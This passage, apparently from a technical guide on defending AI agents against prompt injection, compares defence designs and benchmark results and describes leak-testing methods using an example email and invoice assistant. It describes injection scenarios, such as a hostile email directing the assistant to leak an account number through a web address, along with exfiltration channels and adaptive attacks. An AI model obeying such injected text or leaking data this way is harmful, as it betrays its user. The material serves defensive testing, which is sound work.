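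The practical solution is to narrow the agent's task. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) requires the user's own request to contain every value that determines whom or what an action affects. If Alice writes "pay Leeds Plumbing £240", the payment can go ahead, but if she writes "pay the attached invoice", the system has to ask her to confirm the payee and the amount. The planner also decides which payments to make and which messages to send before the agent reads anything, so an invoice cannot add one. As in other plan-then-execute designs, an injection can still change the body of a message.

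### Combining designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match three of their six patterns to an email and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. Credentials and fences work alongside all of them. For Alice's jobs, reasonable combinations are:

- **Summary:** a read-only credential, a fence that withdraws the mail tool and page fetcher, and a plain-text display.
- **Reply:** a calendar credential that returns only "free" or "busy", a quarantined model that picks the requested time from a fixed list, and ordinary software that fills in a prepared reply to the sender.
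- **Invoice:** a payment credential limited to existing payees, a quarantined model that extracts the amount, and Alice's approval of the exact payment. A fence withdraws every other outgoing tool before the assistant opens the invoice.

The builder has to test the whole combination, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Dongol points out that the unfenced summariser is secure if it has only the inbox or only the page fetcher, but leaks if it has both. Removing a tool can also change the verdict. If the plan already mails a secret to the attacker, an injection that sends the same secret through the page fetcher reveals nothing new. If the builder then removes the mail tool, the page fetch becomes a new leak.

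### What a filter still adds

A filter is useful when the policy permits an action but the content is wrong. For example, a monitor that requires only a trusted context would let the agent accidentally email Alice's account number to her plumber. A pattern matcher would catch that email.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured what a detector adds to a strict monitor. They ran two small open models on the same 13 tasks, with 156 attacks and 78 honest runs for each combination of defence and model. The monitor gave the agent only the permissions its task needed and restricted where confidential data could go. For the detector, they prompted the same model as the agent to classify text, and they also marked untrusted text.

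| Defence | Attacks succeeded, 1.5B model | Honest tasks completed, 1.5B model | Attacks succeeded, 7B model | Honest tasks completed, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Markings and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Strict checks on arguments | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task permissions and flow rule | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
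| Task permissions, flow rule, markings and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

Every attack that got past the strict monitor came from one task, in which the agent put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The markings and detector prevented this, which no permission check can do, but with the smaller model they also cut completion of legitimate tasks from 71% to 44%. With the larger model, no attacks got past the detector, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so this is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who had studied it.

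### Comparisons on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues compared five defences on AgentDojo with 15 open models, 13 of them small. In four of the defences, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces: a program for CaMeL, a list of permitted calls for Progent, a graph of planned calls for IPIGuard, and a planned sequence with a checklist for DRIFT. CapLite instead derives its rules from the tools' descriptions. The table shows averages across the models, with 929 attacks per model.

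| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model wrote a bad list of permitted calls, attacks got through, whereas a bad program for CaMeL usually failed to run and the task was lost. A builder who uses a small model should therefore write the permissions by hand or derive them by fixed rules. Among the models tested, the failure rate did not clearly fall as capability rose, though larger models may write better policies.

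*SecureClaw* (2026) tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on 629 attacks and 97 benign tasks from AgentDojo. Progent let through 24 attacks and completed 59 benign tasks, while CaMeL let through none and completed 29. The SecureClaw system let through 4 attacks and completed 59 benign tasks.

AgentDojo suits designs that fix a plan in advance, because by one count only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, paired with injections to make 560 attack cases. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before checking out, so they resemble Alice's invoice job. The table gives the paper's GPT-4o results for some of the ten defences tested.

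| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a trained filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its program could not adapt to what the agent found. Li and colleagues deliberately used older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack wording. *ATrust* (2026) is more flexible because it expands the set of trusted sources during the run. Across ten combinations of model and benchmark, including AgentDyn, 0.18% to 4.48% of attacks succeeded against it. In eight of the ten, the agent completed more tasks under attack with the defence than without it.

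A defense adapted to a new setting may not perform as well as the original. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style check to agents that work through a command line, and tested each with five models on 200 attack cases. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate could not be distinguished from the undefended agent's. The CaMeL-style version covered only commands and omitted the full interpreter, so its results are not evidence against CaMeL itself.

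These benchmarks mostly measure whether an attacker can trigger an action, so an assessor who cares about secrets needs a separate test. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven designs in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* and concluded that most of them control actions well but handle data theft and indirect leaks poorly.

### Listing every sink

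The test starts with a list of every route by which an outsider could learn something from the agent. For Alice's assistant, the list should include:

- Email recipients, hidden copies, subjects, bodies and attachments.
- Web addresses the assistant opens, and the domain name lookups that come before them.
- Images and links in anything it displays.
- Calendar invitations, comments, payment references and shared files.
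- Error messages, refusals and logs that an outsider can read.
- Saved memory, which a later session may send out.
- The number, order and timing of messages.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds that all of them involved a failure to control information flow, while excessive permissions contributed to six. An assessor who checks only permissions would therefore miss much of the problem.

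### The two-secret test

The assessor can test for leaks directly by running the agent twice with different secrets and the same hostile input, then comparing what reaches each sink. Dongol notes that each proof of a leak supplies such a test, consisting of two secrets, one attacker input, and the observation that distinguishes the runs.

1. Create a test account with an invented account number, and put the hostile email in the inbox.
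2. Run the agent and record everything an outsider could observe.
3. Restore the account, the agent's memory and the inbox to their original state.
4. Change only the account number and run the agent again.
5. Compare the two records, sink by sink.

Suppose the hostile email instructs the assistant to open the attacker's page with Alice's account number in the address. The assessor uses one number ending in 4417 and another ending in 9032.

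| Agent | Attacker's server log, first run | Attacker's server log, second run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | One request, with an address ending in 4417 | One request, with an address ending in 9032 | Fail |
| Fence at the first email | No requests | No requests | Pass |

In the fenced runs, the monitor's private log contains a denied request with a different number each time. This difference is a leak only if an outsider can read the log. If the assistant emails error reports to an outside support company, the same difference in those reports is a failure.

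A model's responses may also vary by chance, so the assessor should run each version several times and compare how often each observation occurs. Differences between runs with the same secret show how much variation to expect from chance alone.

When a pair passes, the result applies only to those two secrets and that hostile email. For example, numbers ending in 4417 and 9031 are both odd, so testing with them would miss an injection that signals only whether the last digit is odd. Two random secrets would also almost never expose the timing leak in exact approvals, because that leak depends on the secret matching the approved reply. The assessor should choose pairs that differ in several ways and include values that match other text in the run.

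The test needs a small change for the reply job, because calendars with different free times should produce different replies. The assessor can keep Alice's free times the same and change only the titles of her appointments, so that any difference in the reply to the stranger is a leak. The invoice job needs a separate check on actions, since a fraudulent payment may reveal nothing. The assessor keeps Alice's data the same, changes the instructions in the invoice, and checks whether the payee or the steps change without her approval.

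### Accidental leaks and honest tasks

Agents also leak data without an attacker, so the assessor should repeat the two-secret test with ordinary mail. For example, the assistant could look up Alice's account number and then write to her plumber about a repair. The email should be the same in both runs apart from random variation. Comparing the runs can catch a partial number or a paraphrase, which a search for all 16 digits would miss. The assessor should also search logs and saved notes for the invented number, even if outsiders can't read them.

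A monitor that denies everything would pass all these tests, and less extreme cases occur in practice. In *CT0* (2026), a fixed pattern matcher stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the matcher.

The assessor should therefore run legitimate versions of all three jobs and record completed tasks, approvals and cost. Some cases should be awkward, such as a meeting request with an unusual time or a first invoice from a new supplier.

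The content of the answers also matters. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested models on 252 tool-use scenarios and measured how often they treated suspicious text as data instead of ignoring it. The commercial models and those trained for security resisted 94% to 100% of attacks, but preserved the text as data in only 31.7% to 72.6% of cases. If a customer emails Alice a complaint that contains an instruction, her summary should still mention the complaint.

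### How to read zero successful attacks

If each of *n* independent attacks succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

With no successes in 1,320 independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.23%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent trials, also with no successes.

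Repeated trials of one task are not independent, so this bound is too low for APPA's 1,320 episodes, which repeat 44 tasks. Aljumaily and colleagues saw no successes in 156 attacks and report a range of 0% to 2% for the success rate, but those attacks covered only 13 tasks. If all the attacks on a task succeeded or failed together, the upper bound would be about 21%.

A test can also show zero successful attacks because the attacks were weak or the agent was inactive. In *GRAD* (2026), only one of 70 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, so almost any defence would have looked good. The assessor should run the attacks on the undefended agent first. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but with each model the agent completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks.

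The defence in *LivePI* (2026) reached zero after its developers added seven rules for the environments they were testing, so they may also have fitted the rules to the test. Those rules may be sensible, but only new tasks can show whether they work elsewhere.

Even a bound from thousands of independent trials applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution, not to an attacker who adapts. *SPILLWAY* (2026) reports no successful attacks in any of twelve test settings with fixed attacks. When software optimised the attacks, success rates were 0.7% to 1.4%. The developers then added rules, and on two new sets of 144 attacks the rates were 0.7% and zero by the benchmark's own count.

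Adapting an attack to a defense does not always help the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent with a small open model and found that Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to target Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one template, so a stronger attack might succeed more often.

### What a proof adds

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, because it applies to every behaviour its assumptions allow. The fence theorem, for example, covers any text an attacker might write. A benchmark covers only the attacks in it, but it tests real software, including mistakes that a proof may assume are absent.

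In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe a system that allows an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to perform it. They prove that the system's core enforces this rule, provided that its records include every influence on the model and that every action passes through it. The available AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show whether the system blocks harmful actions. Checking a formal model of a defence also doesn't establish that the deployed software matches that model.

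An assessor can turn a proof's assumptions into tests. For the fence on Alice's assistant, useful checks include:

- Call the mail tool directly from any code the agent can run. If the message goes out, the monitor does not control every call.
- Request several tools at once, including the inbox and the page fetcher. No page request should go out after the email has entered the context.
- Trigger a refusal and inspect everything an outsider receives, including error messages.
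- Start a fresh session after a hostile email and search its context for text from that email.
- Send Alice a calendar invitation from an outside account. If its text enters the context without triggering the fence, the monitor is treating a stranger's words as trusted.
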